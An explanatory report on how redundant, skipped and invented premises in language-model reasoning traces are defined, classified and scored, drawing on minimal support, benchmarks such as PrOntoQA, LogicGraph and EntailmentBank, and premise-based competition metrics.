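# Redundant, skipped and invented premises in multi-step language-model reasoning

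## What does it mean for a conclusion to depend on its premises?

A large language model is a computer program, usually a neural network, that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. When a problem takes several steps, a model can write out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers call these written steps a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) expresses this as T, A = M(x, C), where the model M receives a prompt x and a context C and returns a trace T and an answer A. In the problems discussed here, the context is every statement given with the problem, whether or not the answer needs it.

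A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long reasoning trace before answering. Developers usually train it with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalizes others. According to *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026), DeepSeek R1's training rewarded correct final answers, while Qwen3's also penalized inconsistencies in the reasoning.

A model can reach the right answer from the wrong statements, or from statements that nobody gave it, and the answer alone won't show this. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that researchers should grade the reasoning trace as well as the answer. Doing so requires a definition of a good trace.

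### Steps, traces and validity

The definitions in *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, by Creswell and Shanahan (2022), stay close to textbook logic. There are four:

- A *reasoning step* is a pair ⟨s, i⟩. The selection s is a set of statements, and the inference i is a single statement.
- A *reasoning trace* is a pair ⟨C, T⟩, where C is the context and T is a sequence of reasoning steps.
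- A trace is *connected* if every statement in every selection either belongs to C or is the inference of an earlier step.
- A trace is *valid* if it is connected and, in each step, the inference follows logically from the selection.

The statements in a selection are the premises of that step. A trace is connected if every premise comes from a legitimate source, even if many of its inferences are invalid.

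A small example makes this concrete. The context has five statements:

- P1. Ada is a lab member.
- P2. All lab members hold a key card.
- P3. Anyone with a key card can enter the store room.
- P4. Lab members attend the Monday meeting.
- P5. Ada owns a bicycle.

The goal is to show that Ada can enter the store room. A good trace takes two steps. Step 1 selects P1 and P2 and infers that Ada holds a key card. Step 2 selects that inference and P3 and infers that Ada can enter the store room. The trace is valid because each step selects only from the context and earlier inferences, and each inference follows from the statements selected.

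In logical notation, with a for Ada, the context is L(a), ∀x(L(x) → K(x)), ∀x(K(x) → E(x)), ∀x(L(x) → M(x)) and B(a), and the goal is E(a). This translation involves a judgment that most readers won't notice making. P2 is about people who "hold" a key card and P3 is about anyone "with" one, and the proof works only if K stands for both.

### Minimal support

Suppose that step 1 selects P1, P2 and P5, and still infers that Ada holds a key card. P5, the premise about the bicycle, is irrelevant to that conclusion, yet the trace remains valid under all four definitions. The trace is connected because P5 is in the context, and the conclusion still follows because in classical logic adding a premise never makes a valid argument invalid. Relevance logicians have long objected to this feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relevance Logic* gives an example that classical logic counts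 as valid, in which the premise is "The moon is made of green cheese" and the conclusion is that either it is raining in Ecuador now or it is not.

To catch the bicycle, one needs a further condition. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, a benchmark of logic problems with several correct proofs each, define it as follows. A set S of given premises is a *minimal support* for a goal G if

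S ⊢ G, and for every proper subset S′ ⊊ S, S′ ⊬ G.

In words, S entails G, but no longer does if any premise is removed from S. This condition is much older than language models and has several names. Logicians who work on probability call such a set "minimally sufficient", a term that *Probabilistic consequence relations* (2024) introduces with background from a 1975 paper by Adams and Levine. In work on satisfiability, the problem of whether a logical formula can be true at all, *Towards a theory of good SAT representations* (2013) uses "minimal premise set". *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025) uses "minimal inference", and *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs* (Yang, Chen and Sattler, 2026) uses "justification".

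For Ada, the minimal support is {P1, P2, P3}. Without P1, Ada might be a visitor who owns a bicycle and has no card. Without P2, Ada might be a lab member without a card. Without P3, Ada's card might open only some other door. P4 and P5 can be true in all three cases, so they can't replace any of the missing premises.

To check that a support is minimal, it is enough to remove each premise in turn and test whether the goal still follows from the rest. The definition covers all 2ⁿ − 1 proper subsets of a set of n premises, but if a smaller subset entailed the goal, so would any larger subset containing it. Only n checks are therefore needed, which for Ada means three instead of seven. The same reasoning shows that every goal that follows from a finite context has at least one minimal support, which can be found by deleting statements from the context one at a time until no more can be removed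 without the goal ceasing to follow.

Minimality also handles the green cheese example. "Either it is raining or it is not" follows from no premises, so its minimal support is the empty set and the premise about the moon is redundant. The one exception is a context that contradicts itself. Classical logic lets any conclusion follow from a contradiction, so two contradictory statements about bicycles would count as a minimal support for Ada's entering the store room. Wu and colleagues avoid this by discarding any problem whose premises cannot all be true together.

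### Three ways to go wrong

Using minimal support, we can write a trace for each of the three failures. A *redundant premise* is one that the trace cites but the conclusion does not need. A *skipped premise* is one that the conclusion needs but the trace does not use. An *invented fact* is a statement that the trace uses as a premise even though it is neither in the context nor derived from it.

| Trace | Step 1 | Step 2 | Connected? | Valid? |
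| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | P1, P2 → Ada holds a key card | Ada holds a key card, P3 → Ada can enter | Yes | Yes |
| Redundant premise | P1, P2, P5 → Ada holds a key card | Ada holds a key card, P3 → Ada can enter | Yes | Yes |
| Skipped premise | P1 → Ada holds a key card | Ada holds a key card, P3 → Ada can enter | Yes | No |
| Invented fact | P1, "lab members know the door code" → Ada knows the door code | Ada knows the door code, "anyone who knows the door code can enter" → Ada can enter | No | No |

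The trace that omits P2 fails at step 1, because being a lab member does not by itself give anyone a card. In the trace with the door code, each inference follows from its selection, so the only problem is where the premises come from. To finish, that trace needs a second invented premise, that a code opens the door, which the context never mentions. The door-code trace is invalid only because Creswell and Shanahan made connectedness part of validity.

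All four traces end with the same correct answer, so a grader who looks only at the answer gives them all full marks. A grader who checks for validity still passes the trace with the bicycle.

### When there is more than one support

The context about Ada has exactly one minimal support, but many contexts have several. In the opening example of *LogicGraph*, Emma could enter a vault with a PIN (premises P1, P4 and P6), a fingerprint (P2, P5 and P6), or a security escort (P3 and P7). Each set is a minimal support. The escort set is smaller, but the PIN set is still minimal because removing any one of its premises leaves a set that no longer supports the conclusion.

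Whether a conclusion needs a premise often depends on the route used to reach it. Suppose the context about Ada also included "Ada holds a key card". That statement and P3 would form a second minimal support. A trace using it could leave out P1 and P2 without skipping a premise it needs, and P3 would be the only premise that every route requires. A grader that accepted only {P1, P2, P3} would mark that trace wrong.

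Benchmark designers differ in how they handle conclusions that have more than one proof. Wu and colleagues build problems with 2 to 19 proof paths each and ask models to list as many as they can. Yang and colleagues draw their problems from large formal catalogues of medical, food and biological terms and use the smallest justification as the official answer. They then add only statements that belong to no justification of the conclusion, so that one correct answer remains.

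Minimality can also apply to a single step. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) define a step's premises as the earlier steps that are enough to verify it, with no unnecessary ones included. On this definition, the premises of Ada's second step are "Ada holds a key card" and P3. P1 and P2 support it only through step 1.

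A trace can be minimal at every step without being minimal as a whole. Suppose a trace first combines P1 and P5 into "Ada is a lab member who owns a bicycle", then combines that with P2 to infer that Ada holds a key card, and finishes as before. Each inference needs everything in its selection, but the trace as a whole does not need P5. *Two forms of minimality in ASPIC+* (2017), on a formal system for representing arguments, contains a clearer case, in which p and q give r, r gives s, s gives t, and t gives r again. That derivation of r uses every rule, but the first rule alone would have been enough.

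### Three meanings of "causal"

Papers on language-model reasoning often call a premise or a step "causal", and they don't all mean the same thing.

In one sense, a conclusion depends on the premises it logically needs. P1, P2 and P3 are causal in this sense and P5 is not, which is why some authors call a redundant premise "non-causal". Anyone could check this by hand, without reference to a model.

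A conclusion can also depend on a written step causally, meaning that the step affects the answer the model computes. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, test for this by replacing the model's internal representation of a step with that of a different step. If the answer changes to the one the replacement implies, they count the step as load-bearing. They are concerned that a model may write down an intermediate result and then compute its answer internally without using that result.

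A premise can be logically necessary for a conclusion without affecting the model's answer, or affect the answer without being necessary. A model might write the correct trace about Ada when it would have answered "yes" regardless, because puzzles of this kind usually end that way. The conclusion then needs three premises, none of which affected the answer. Or the model might cite the bicycle, and answer "no" once someone changes the bicycle to a car. P5 would then affect the answer despite having no logical role. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish validity, which means that the line of reasoning is sound, from faithfulness, which means that the trace reflects what the model relied on.

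Philosophers similarly distinguish between a person having reasons for a belief and holding the belief for those reasons (Moore, 2023, *Can the Epistemic Basing Relation be a Brain Process?*). For example, a juror may know the evidence of guilt but vote to convict out of dislike for the defendant. *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes causal theories, which hold that a belief is based on a reason only if the reason caused the belief in an appropriate way.

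The words "necessary" and "sufficient" are easy to misread because the two literatures use them differently. When Mukherjee and colleagues call a set of premises necessary and sufficient, they mean that one can verify the step from those premises, but not if any of them is removed. In *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), which adapts definitions by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a step is necessary if the model needed it to produce the correct answer. P2 is always necessary for Ada's conclusion in the first sense, but whether it is necessary in the second sense depends on the model, since a model that guesses well may not need it.

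Some early usage did not separate logical consequence from dependence. Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins (2022), in *Selection-Inference*, called a trace causal when each step "follows from, and depends on, the previous step". Whether a step follows is a matter of logic, but it depends on the previous step because the part of their system that draws an inference sees only the statements selected just before. They added that letting the model make up facts during selection would remove the causal aspect of the trace. Their usage therefore excludes the invented door code, but not a selection that includes the bicycle.

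The remaining meaning is the everyday one, in which one event brings about another. In *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, a "causal premise" is any statement of the form "X causes Y". *CLEAR-3K* (2025) tests whether models can tell that one fact really explains another. Answering these questions about the world does not establish whether a trace has used its premises properly. If the store room's log records only real entries and shows Ada entering at nine, then it follows that Ada entered at nine. The entry caused the log line, but in the argument the log line is a premise and the entry is the conclusion.

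## How do the three failures differ, and which cases are hard to classify?

Each of the three failures closely resembles something that is either a different fault or not a fault. We can tell them apart by looking at a step that draws an inference i from selected premises s. The *available statements* at that step are the context and the inferences from earlier steps.

- The step has a *redundant premise* if s entails i and some smaller part of s does too.
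- The step has a *skipped premise* if s does not entail i, but s together with other available statements does.
- The step has an *invented fact* if s contains a statement that is not available.

In an *invalid deduction*, i does not follow even from s and all the available statements together, as in "Ada owns a bicycle, so she owns a car."

These conditions sometimes lead to odd classifications. "Ada owns a bicycle, so she can enter the store room" counts as a skipped premise, because the context does prove that Ada can enter. But once the missing premises are added, the step's only stated premise, that Ada owns a bicycle, is redundant. Most people would call the step an invalid deduction, with some justification.

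### PrOntoQA's three questions

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced an influential way of sorting reasoning steps. Its dataset, PrOntoQA, consists of computer-generated logic puzzles, each with exactly one reference proof. In the paper's main example, the context includes the premises that cats are carnivores, carnivores are not herbivorous, and carnivores are mammals. The model must decide whether Fae, a cat, is not herbivorous. The reference proof goes from cat to carnivore to not herbivorous.

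A program translates each sentence of the model's trace into logic and asks three questions about it:

- *Is it valid?* A step is strictly valid if it follows by the rules that the reference proofs use, and broadly valid if it needs a further rule.
- *Is it atomic?* An atomic step takes exactly one application of a rule.
- *Is it useful?* A step is misleading if it starts from statements in the reference proof and arrives at one outside it.

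| Step in the trace | Valid? | Atomic? | Useful? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fae is a cat and cats are carnivores, so Fae is a carnivore | Strictly | Yes | Yes |
| Fae is a cat, so Fae is a carnivore (the rule about cats goes unstated) | Strictly | No | Yes |
| Fae is a carnivore and carnivores are mammals, so Fae is a mammal | Strictly | Yes | No |
| Cats are carnivores and carnivores are not herbivorous, so cats are not herbivorous | Broadly | No | Yes |
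| Every carnivore is a cat | No | – | – |

The three questions do not correspond exactly to the three failures. "Fae is a mammal" is a useless step rather than a redundant premise, because the step needs both of its premises but its conclusion does not help reach the answer. It becomes a redundant premise only if a later step cites it without needing it. PrOntoQA cannot detect redundant citations, because its program ignores what the trace cites and determines separately which statements prove each sentence.

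Atomicity is the closest match to skipped premises, but it covers two kinds of omission. A trace can leave out a rule from the context, as in the second row, or an intermediate conclusion, as when it jumps from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a mammal". The program classifies both as non-atomic because its proof system counts even repeating a statement from the context as a step.

The label "invalid" also covers two different faults, faulty deductions and invented facts. The paper's example of an invalid step, "Every carnivore is a cat," is an invented fact, because the model does not derive it from anything.

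Another trace in the paper shows how one failure can follow another. The puzzle uses made-up words, and the task is to decide whether Alex, a zumpus, is hot. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, correctly reaches "Alex is a dumpus". One more step would finish the proof, because the context includes the rule that dumpuses are not hot. InstructGPT skips that rule and moves on to vumpuses and then numpuses, about which the context has no further rule. It then invents the premise that numpuses are jompuses, concludes that Alex is feisty, and answers "True". Saparov and He describe this as a misleading step that eventually leads to an invalid one.

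### LogicGraph's six categories

Wu and colleagues sort errors differently in their LogicGraph benchmark. Three of their categories concern understanding the context and three concern drawing conclusions from it. A step can have errors of both kinds.

| Category | Example | Closest failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic misinterpretation | The model reads "if A, then B" as "if B, then A" | Invented fact, if the trace states the reversed rule |
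| Information omission | John has no medical insurance, but the trace sends him for a procedure that requires it | Skipped premise, though see below |
| Fact hallucination | John visits a hospital, and the trace assumes he has cancer | Invented fact |
| Invalid deduction | Rain makes the ground wet and the ground is wet, so it is raining | None |
| Rule misapplication | The trace applies a rule about doctors to John, who is a driver | None |
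| Insufficient premise | C requires both A and B, and the trace infers C from A alone | Skipped premise, if B is available |

Wu and colleagues have no category for redundant premises. They test each step against its cited premises with Prover9, a program that mechanically checks whether formal statements entail a conclusion, and adding a redundant premise to a valid step never makes it fail that test.

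Two of the examples are hard to classify. In the last one, Wu and colleagues say that B is unknown or false, so the trace has no available premise to skip, and the step is an invalid deduction. In the insurance example, the trace does not use a statement that counts against its conclusion. In classical logic, leaving a statement unused cannot by itself produce a false conclusion from true premises. If the trace concludes that John goes ahead with the procedure, it must also contain either an assumption that he was insured or an invalid inference.

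### Bad premises and bad inferences

Adding an invented fact can always make an invalid deduction valid. For example, "if the ground is wet, it is raining" makes the rain argument valid, and "John is a doctor" does the same for the deduction from the rule about doctors. The classification therefore depends on whether the added premise appears in the trace. A model that reverses a rule has made an invalid deduction, unless it states the reversed rule and then applies it correctly, in which case it has invented a fact.

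The same false statement can also be classified either way, depending on the context. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of a statement that Einstein died in 1965. If the problem states that he died in 1955, the statement conflicts with the given information. If earlier steps state only that he was born in 1879 and died aged 76, the error is in the arithmetic.

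*Are Large Language Models Really Good Logical Reasoners?* (2023) made a similar distinction between errors in selecting evidence and errors in the reasoning process. Its evidence errors included selecting the wrong statements and "hallucination", which it defined to include facts that contradict the context or cannot be verified from it.

*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, keeps the distinction because the two faults need different repairs. Someone has to go back to the source if a calculation uses an unsupported value, but only has to redo the arithmetic if the value is right and the arithmetic is wrong.

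To test whether people can tell unsupported premises from invalid inferences, two annotators independently labeled 48 traces. Their agreement was 0.65 on unsupported premises and 0.73 on invalid inferences, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In 41 traces, they agreed on where the first error was or that there was none, and in 40 of those they also agreed on its type. At least for first errors, they disagreed more about whether and where an error occurred than about its type.

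### Accumulation errors

A step can be sound in itself and still rest on an incorrect earlier step. Mukherjee and colleagues call this an *accumulation error*. They call a miscalculation or logical inconsistency within a step a *native error*. A step is correct only if it contains no native error and all its premises are correct.

Yu and colleagues describe an example where the task is to find the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. The trace gives the remainder of 1024 as 29 instead of 1 and also gets the other three remainders wrong. It then multiplies these values and arrives at 27 instead of 3. The wrong remainders are native errors and the later products inherit them, so correcting only the final number would not fix the derivation.

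Steps that follow a mistake may not depend on it, so the many evaluations that discard everything after the first mistake are too crude. In another of Yu and colleagues' examples, the task is to decide which pairs of clues are enough to determine a two-digit number. The trace correctly shows that clues I and II are enough, as are clues I and III. It then includes the false claim that clues II and III are also enough, although both give only the difference between the digits. No later step uses that claim, so there is no accumulation error.

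Accumulation errors can also occur when every statement in a trace is true. Suppose a trace infers that Ada holds a key card from P1 alone, skipping P2, and then uses the card to show that she can enter the store room. Ada does hold a card, and the second inference is valid. The second step is an accumulation error if a premise counts as incorrect when its derivation is flawed, but the step is correct if only false premises count as incorrect. In mathematics a step usually includes its derivation, which favors the first reading.

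### Compressed steps

Models, like people, often leave out obvious steps. If a trace still cites every premise it needs and lacks only an intermediate conclusion, it is reasonable to call the step compressed and not count it as a skipped premise.

Two examples from Wu and colleagues show why the test is useful. In one, a trace by the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B combines three cited statements in a single step: a research team or a medicinal plant is present, a research team rules out infection, and a medicinal plant rules out infection. It concludes that there is no infection. Prover9 confirms the step, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a language model acting as judge without a prover, rejects it.

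In the other example, a trace by QwQ-32B, also from Alibaba, concludes that something is "controlled" because it is operational and has dispensers. The context contains a rule that would justify this step, but the trace does not cite it. Prover9 rejects the step, while the language-model judges accept it. Wu and colleagues think the judges fill in the missing rule themselves.

PrOntoQA would count that second step as valid, as the judges did, because its program searches the whole context for a proof. It labels a step with an unstated rule valid but non-atomic. In LogicGraph, Wu and colleagues test only the premises that the trace cites, so "Fae is a cat, so Fae is a carnivore" passes PrOntoQA's check and fails LogicGraph's. Both results are correct because the checks measure different things. PrOntoQA tests whether the conclusion follows from the problem, while LogicGraph tests whether the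 trace has given enough support for it, and a trace that skips a premise has not.

Lee and Hockenmaier add a category between the two. They say that if a trace omits a step, the next step may still be valid but is *incoherent*, because the reader cannot see where it came from. They acknowledge that such judgments are subjective.

Some models skip steps because they were trained to. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) first trained small models on full solutions in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?* They then asked the models for shorter solutions, kept those with correct answers and trained new models on the short and full solutions together. In one example, the full solution divides an equation by C, then A, then B, while the shorter one divides by all three at once.

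On a disguised algebra task, the initial model was asked to use one step fewer than the full solution. It produced the requested number of steps but got only about 8% of the answers right. After five rounds of training, Llama 2 (a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta) averaged 2.43 steps instead of 3.19 on familiar problems, and its accuracy stayed at 99.8%. On somewhat harder problems, it also used fewer steps, and its accuracy rose from 85.9% to 90.7%.

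So a missing line is weak evidence of a reasoning failure. In this algebra task, each line follows from the one before, and a solution can skip a line without losing any information from the problem. Still, Liu and colleagues kept short solutions because the answers were right and did not check each step, so some of the shortened derivations may be unsound.

### Common knowledge

Almost any argument in ordinary language relies on unstated assumptions. The proof about Ada, for example, assumes that someone who "holds" a card is someone "with" a card. If every such assumption counted as a skipped premise when left out and an invented fact when written down, almost no trace would pass.

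Annotators disagree about which steps an explanation needs. Lee and Hockenmaier mention the statement "A part of something is present in that something", from a collection of explanations for science questions. One group of researchers marked it as necessary and another as unnecessary.

Yu and colleagues point out that a true statement can still be unsupported if the task requires answers to come from a particular document. But in an open-ended search for facts, failing to find a source leaves the claim unknown. For self-contained puzzles, a workable rule is to allow premises that only state what words mean, and to require claims about particular people or things to come from the context. Under this rule, "Ada knows the door code" is invented if it doesn't come from the context, even if it is true. General facts about the world are harder to classify, so a benchmark has to state its own rule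 for them. PrOntoQA avoids most of this problem by using words like "wumpus", about which nobody has background knowledge.

### Two proofs of the same conclusion

In the vault example, Emma can enter with a PIN (P1, P4 and P6) or a security escort (P3 and P7). If a trace cites P1, P3 and P7, P1 is redundant, although the PIN proof needs it. The premise about Ada's bicycle is irrelevant in a stronger sense, because no minimal support contains it.

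Suppose a trace gives both proofs in full and cites all five premises for its conclusion. Removing any one premise leaves the other proof intact, so each premise is redundant by the definition above, even though the second proof may serve as a check. The sensible remedy is to separate the proofs before testing for redundancy, as Wu and colleagues do before checking a model's answers.

Accumulation errors are also harder to classify when a conclusion has two proofs. If the trace invented Emma's PIN but the escort proof is sound, the conclusion is still adequately supported. Mukherjee and colleagues count a step as an accumulation error if any of its premises is incorrect, and they require its set of premises to be minimal. Here there are two minimal sets, so whether the step counts as an accumulation error depends on which one the annotator chooses. Yu and colleagues leave the question of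 reuse open when a trace offers several derivations and there isn't enough evidence to choose between them.

### Exploration and temporary assumptions

Reasoning models often try an approach, detect a problem and start again. Counting every statement in an abandoned attempt as a redundant premise would be strange. Saparov and He count a proof as correct if some path of acceptable steps leads from the premises to the conclusion, whatever else the trace contains. Yu and colleagues likewise say that a long failed branch can be harmless if the model discards it before answering.

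This seems right for a puzzle where only the answer and its proof matter, but it is less reassuring when a model acts as it reasons. Nwadike and colleagues note that, for an AI agent using tools, one wrong intermediate step can cause problems later even if the final answer is correct. If the agent deletes a file because of a mistaken belief, the file stays deleted even after the agent drops that belief.

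Some statements look invented but are only temporary assumptions. For example, one could prove that Ada can enter the store room by first supposing that she cannot. Then she has no key card (by P3), so she is not a lab member (by P2), which contradicts P1. The opening assumption is neither in the context nor an earlier inference, so this valid proof would count as disconnected under a literal reading of Creswell and Shanahan's definition. But the proof drops its assumption at the end, whereas an invented fact is kept. Wu and colleagues' version of the argument form avoids this problem by keeping the assumption inside "if" statements. In their version, if p implies both q and not-q, then p is false.

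### Sound deductions from a misread problem

In a graph-coloring problem, the model must color the points of a network so that no two connected points share a color. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (Heyman and Zylberberg, 2025) tested reasoning models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google and xAI on such problems. Most of the problems had eight points and four colors, and the prompt listed every connection. The models' most common mistake was to say that a coloring was impossible when one existed.

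Many of these traces included connections that were not in the prompt. Each extra connection adds a constraint, which can make a solvable problem impossible. For DeepSeek-R1, 33 of 39 wrong "impossible" answers on the mathematical version of the problems would have been right if the invented connections had existed. For Grok 3 Mini Beta on its low-effort setting, this was true of 17 of 143, so most of these errors need another explanation.

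A trace might mention an invented connection without relying on it, so Heyman and Zylberberg also ran a test that looked only at answers. The models most often invented a connection between the two highest-numbered points, 6 and 7, so the test used solvable problems that lacked this connection and would become impossible if a model added it. Almost all the models had higher error rates on these problems than on similar ones without this property. This is good evidence that the invented connections caused many of the errors.

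These errors begin with an invented fact, and the steps that depend on it are accumulation errors. Checking only whether each step follows from the previous ones would miss the problem, since the deductions may be correct for a different graph. In some traces, the model corrected the invented connection before answering, so the invention counts as an abandoned attempt. Heyman and Zylberberg did not look for connections that the models forgot, because omissions from a trace are harder to find than additions. This also complicates any comparison of skipped premises with invented facts.

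A model can invent much more than a single connection. *Where Deduction Breaks Down*, a study of research-level mathematics problems, describes models that invent a theoretical framework that does not apply to the problem and then reason coherently within it. The study treats citing nonexistent theorems as a separate failure. Under this report's definitions, a nonexistent theorem is plainly an invented fact, but an inapplicable framework is harder to classify because the invented premise may be the unstated assumption that the framework fits the problem.

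## How are these errors counted, and how common are they?

The simplest way to count these errors is to compare the premises a model cites with a list of the correct ones, which researchers call the gold premises. There are several ways to turn the comparison into a number:

- *Precision* is the share of the cited premises that are gold premises.
- *Recall* is the share of the gold premises that the model cites.
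- *Premise F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals twice the number of premises in both sets, divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes.
- *Jaccard similarity* is the number of premises in both sets, divided by the number in at least one of them.
- *Exact match* is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model cites P1, P3 and P5 to show that Ada can enter the store room, but the gold premises are P1, P2 and P3. Two of the three cited premises are correct, and the model cites two of the three gold premises, so precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3. The two sets share two of their four distinct premises, so the Jaccard similarity is 1/2. If the model also cites the invented fact "Ada knows the door code", precision falls to 1/2 while recall stays at 2/3. F1 is then 4/7, or about 0.57, and the Jaccard similarity is 2/5.

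| Premises cited | Precision | Recall | F1 | Jaccard | Do they entail the conclusion? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P1, P2, P3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| P1, P2, P3, P5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.75 | Yes |
| P1, P3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 | No |
| P1, P2, P3, P4, P5 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | Yes |
| P1, P3, P5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | No |
| P1, P3, P5, door code | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.40 | No |

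F1 is a weak measure of whether the argument works. Adding the bicycle statement to a correct proof gives 0.86 and leaving out P2 gives 0.80, although only the omission breaks the proof. A model that cites the whole context gets 0.75, more than a real attempt that makes two mistakes. Citing everything scores this well only because the context is short. With three gold premises among 30 statements, it would give an F1 of 0.18.

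F1 and Jaccard similarity rank two citations in the same order, because F1 = 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard similarity. An F1 of 0.67 in one paper is equivalent to a Jaccard similarity of 0.50 in another. Neither measure distinguishes the bicycle from the door code, since both count as wrong citations. If a test accepts only the numbers of given statements, a model can't cite an invented fact, though it may still rely on one in its written reasoning.

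A bigger problem appears when the conclusion has a second proof. Add two statements to the context:

- P6. Ada carries a visitor pass.
- P7. Anyone with a visitor pass can enter the store room.

Now {P6, P7} is also a minimal support, so a model that cites those two premises has given a valid proof with no redundant premises. But it scores zero on every measure against the gold set {P1, P2, P3}, the same as a model that cites only the bicycle premise. To fix this, a grader can either list every minimal support and keep the best score, or skip the gold list and check directly whether the cited premises entail the conclusion.

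### Where the gold proofs come from

For computer-generated puzzles, a program can list the proofs. *ProofWriter* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2020) used short sets of facts and rules in simple English, such as "Charlie is blue" and "If someone is blue then they are kind". Its dataset includes every proof of each provable answer, and some of the deepest questions have more than 3,000 proofs. Wu and colleagues list ProofWriter as having one proof per problem, which doesn't fit that description.

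Tafjord and colleagues counted a generated proof as correct only if it exactly matched a gold proof. They compared their system, ProofWriter, with an earlier one called PRover. On questions that needed five steps of reasoning, both systems gave the right answer 99.3% of the time, but only 65.1% of PRover's proofs were correct, compared with 86.4% of ProofWriter's.

Invented facts are also harder to define in one version of the dataset, which treats anything that cannot be proved as false. If nothing in the context shows that Dave is kind, the rules allow a proof to use "Dave is not kind" as a premise, even though the context never states it.

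Proofs about ordinary subjects have to be written by people. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, which contains 1,840 proofs of answers to grade-school science questions. Each proof is a tree whose leaves are given statements and whose root is the answer. Three trained annotators wrote the proofs, taking about 20 minutes per question and roughly 600 hours in total.

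The easiest task gives a model only the leaves, and a harder one mixes in distractors to make 30 sentences in total. Dalvi and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model on each task. With distractors, its average F1 on the leaves was 89.1%, but it picked exactly the right set for only 48.8% of the questions, so more than half of its answers had a premise error. In the same setting, 25.6% of its trees matched the gold tree in full.

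The automatic score accepts only the gold tree or a reordering of it, which is too strict. When people rated 50 trees from the task without distractors, they accepted 58%, while the automatic score for that task was about 35%. Often the model had used the same premises but grouped them differently, for instance by combining three sentences in two steps when the gold tree used one step. Such a tree gets 100% for its leaves and 0% for its steps.

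Dalvi and colleagues also examined 100 individual steps from imperfect trees. About 30% were correct. Among the steps that failed, 47% drew a conclusion that did not follow from the cited sentences but used knowledge stated elsewhere in the context. These are skipped premises as defined here. Another 41% repeated one of the cited sentences. In a separate sample of 50 imperfect trees, about half had wrong or missing leaves. One tree, about why mosquitoes move towards carbon dioxide, left out the fact that mosquitoes eat animal blood, so nothing in the proof connected animals to food.

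### How strict should a proof score be?

For PrOntoQA, Saparov and He report four versions of proof accuracy, which differ in the steps they accept on the path to the conclusion. *Strict proof accuracy* requires every step on the path to be strictly valid and atomic. *Skip accuracy* also allows strictly valid steps that are not atomic. *Broad accuracy* instead allows broadly valid steps, and *valid accuracy* allows both.

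Saparov and He compared the four scores with answer accuracy across 48 experiments of 400 problems each. Answer accuracy tracked the skip and valid scores well but the strict and broad scores poorly. They conclude that the most permissive score is the best measure of reasoning ability. I don't think this settles which score to use for counting skipped premises, because a model can leave out a rule and still answer correctly. The strict score is the relevant one for checking whether the written trace contains everything the conclusion needs.

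The best model in that study was a 2022 version of InstructGPT. On five-step problems with made-up words, 93.2% of its steps were strictly valid, 2.4% were broadly valid and 5.9% were invalid (the published shares sum to slightly more than 100%). About 2.4% of steps skipped something, although none of the worked examples in the prompt did. When a proof failed, the first departure from the reference path was most often a valid but misleading step.

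Creswell and Shanahan used Jaccard similarity to compare the premises a system selected with the gold premises. They excluded problems on which the system answered "Unknown", so a system that gives that answer on hard problems can score higher than one that attempts them. They separately measured the share of problems on which a system made up facts, which ranged from 0% to 60% depending on the system.

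### Premise scores in two competitions

Two recent competitions scored systems partly on the premises they cited. *Bridging LLMs and Symbolic Reasoning in Educational QA Systems* (Nguyen, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes one, in which systems answered questions about university regulations. Each system received a question and a numbered list of premises, and had to return an answer, the numbers of the supporting premises and an explanation.

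In the selection rounds, half of each question's score was for the answer and half for the premises, both graded by exact match. But if either was wrong, the whole question scored zero. A system that correctly said Ada can enter, but cited the premise about the bicycle along with P1, P2 and P3, would score zero, the same as one that said she can't.

Nguyen and colleagues defend exact match by arguing that each question has only one minimal set of supporting premises. I doubt this always holds, because their method for generating problems derives some premises from pairs of others. If a derived premise and its source pair appear in the same context, any conclusion that uses the derived premise has a second set of supporting premises, just as the conclusion about Ada would if the context also stated that she holds a key card.

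The highest score by a finalist in either selection phase was 25.80, with 50 questions in each phase. The final selection scores are exact weighted averages of the phase scores, so the phase scores must include the bonus that teams could earn for reporting errors in the dataset. The 25.80 is therefore not a count of questions answered correctly. The rules favored open models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, so the scores are weak evidence about larger models.

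The 2026 edition replaced exact match with premise F1. According to Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CoTu at EXACT 2026*, an answer to a regulation question now earned half its score for correctness and half for F1 against the gold premises, with a small bonus for speed in the automated rounds. Leaving out that bonus, here is what a system that correctly answers "yes" about Ada would get under each rule:

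| Premises cited | 2025 rule | 2026 rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P1, P2, P3 | 1 | 1 |
| P1, P2, P3, P5 | 0 | 0.93 |
| P1, P3, P5 | 0 | 0.83 |
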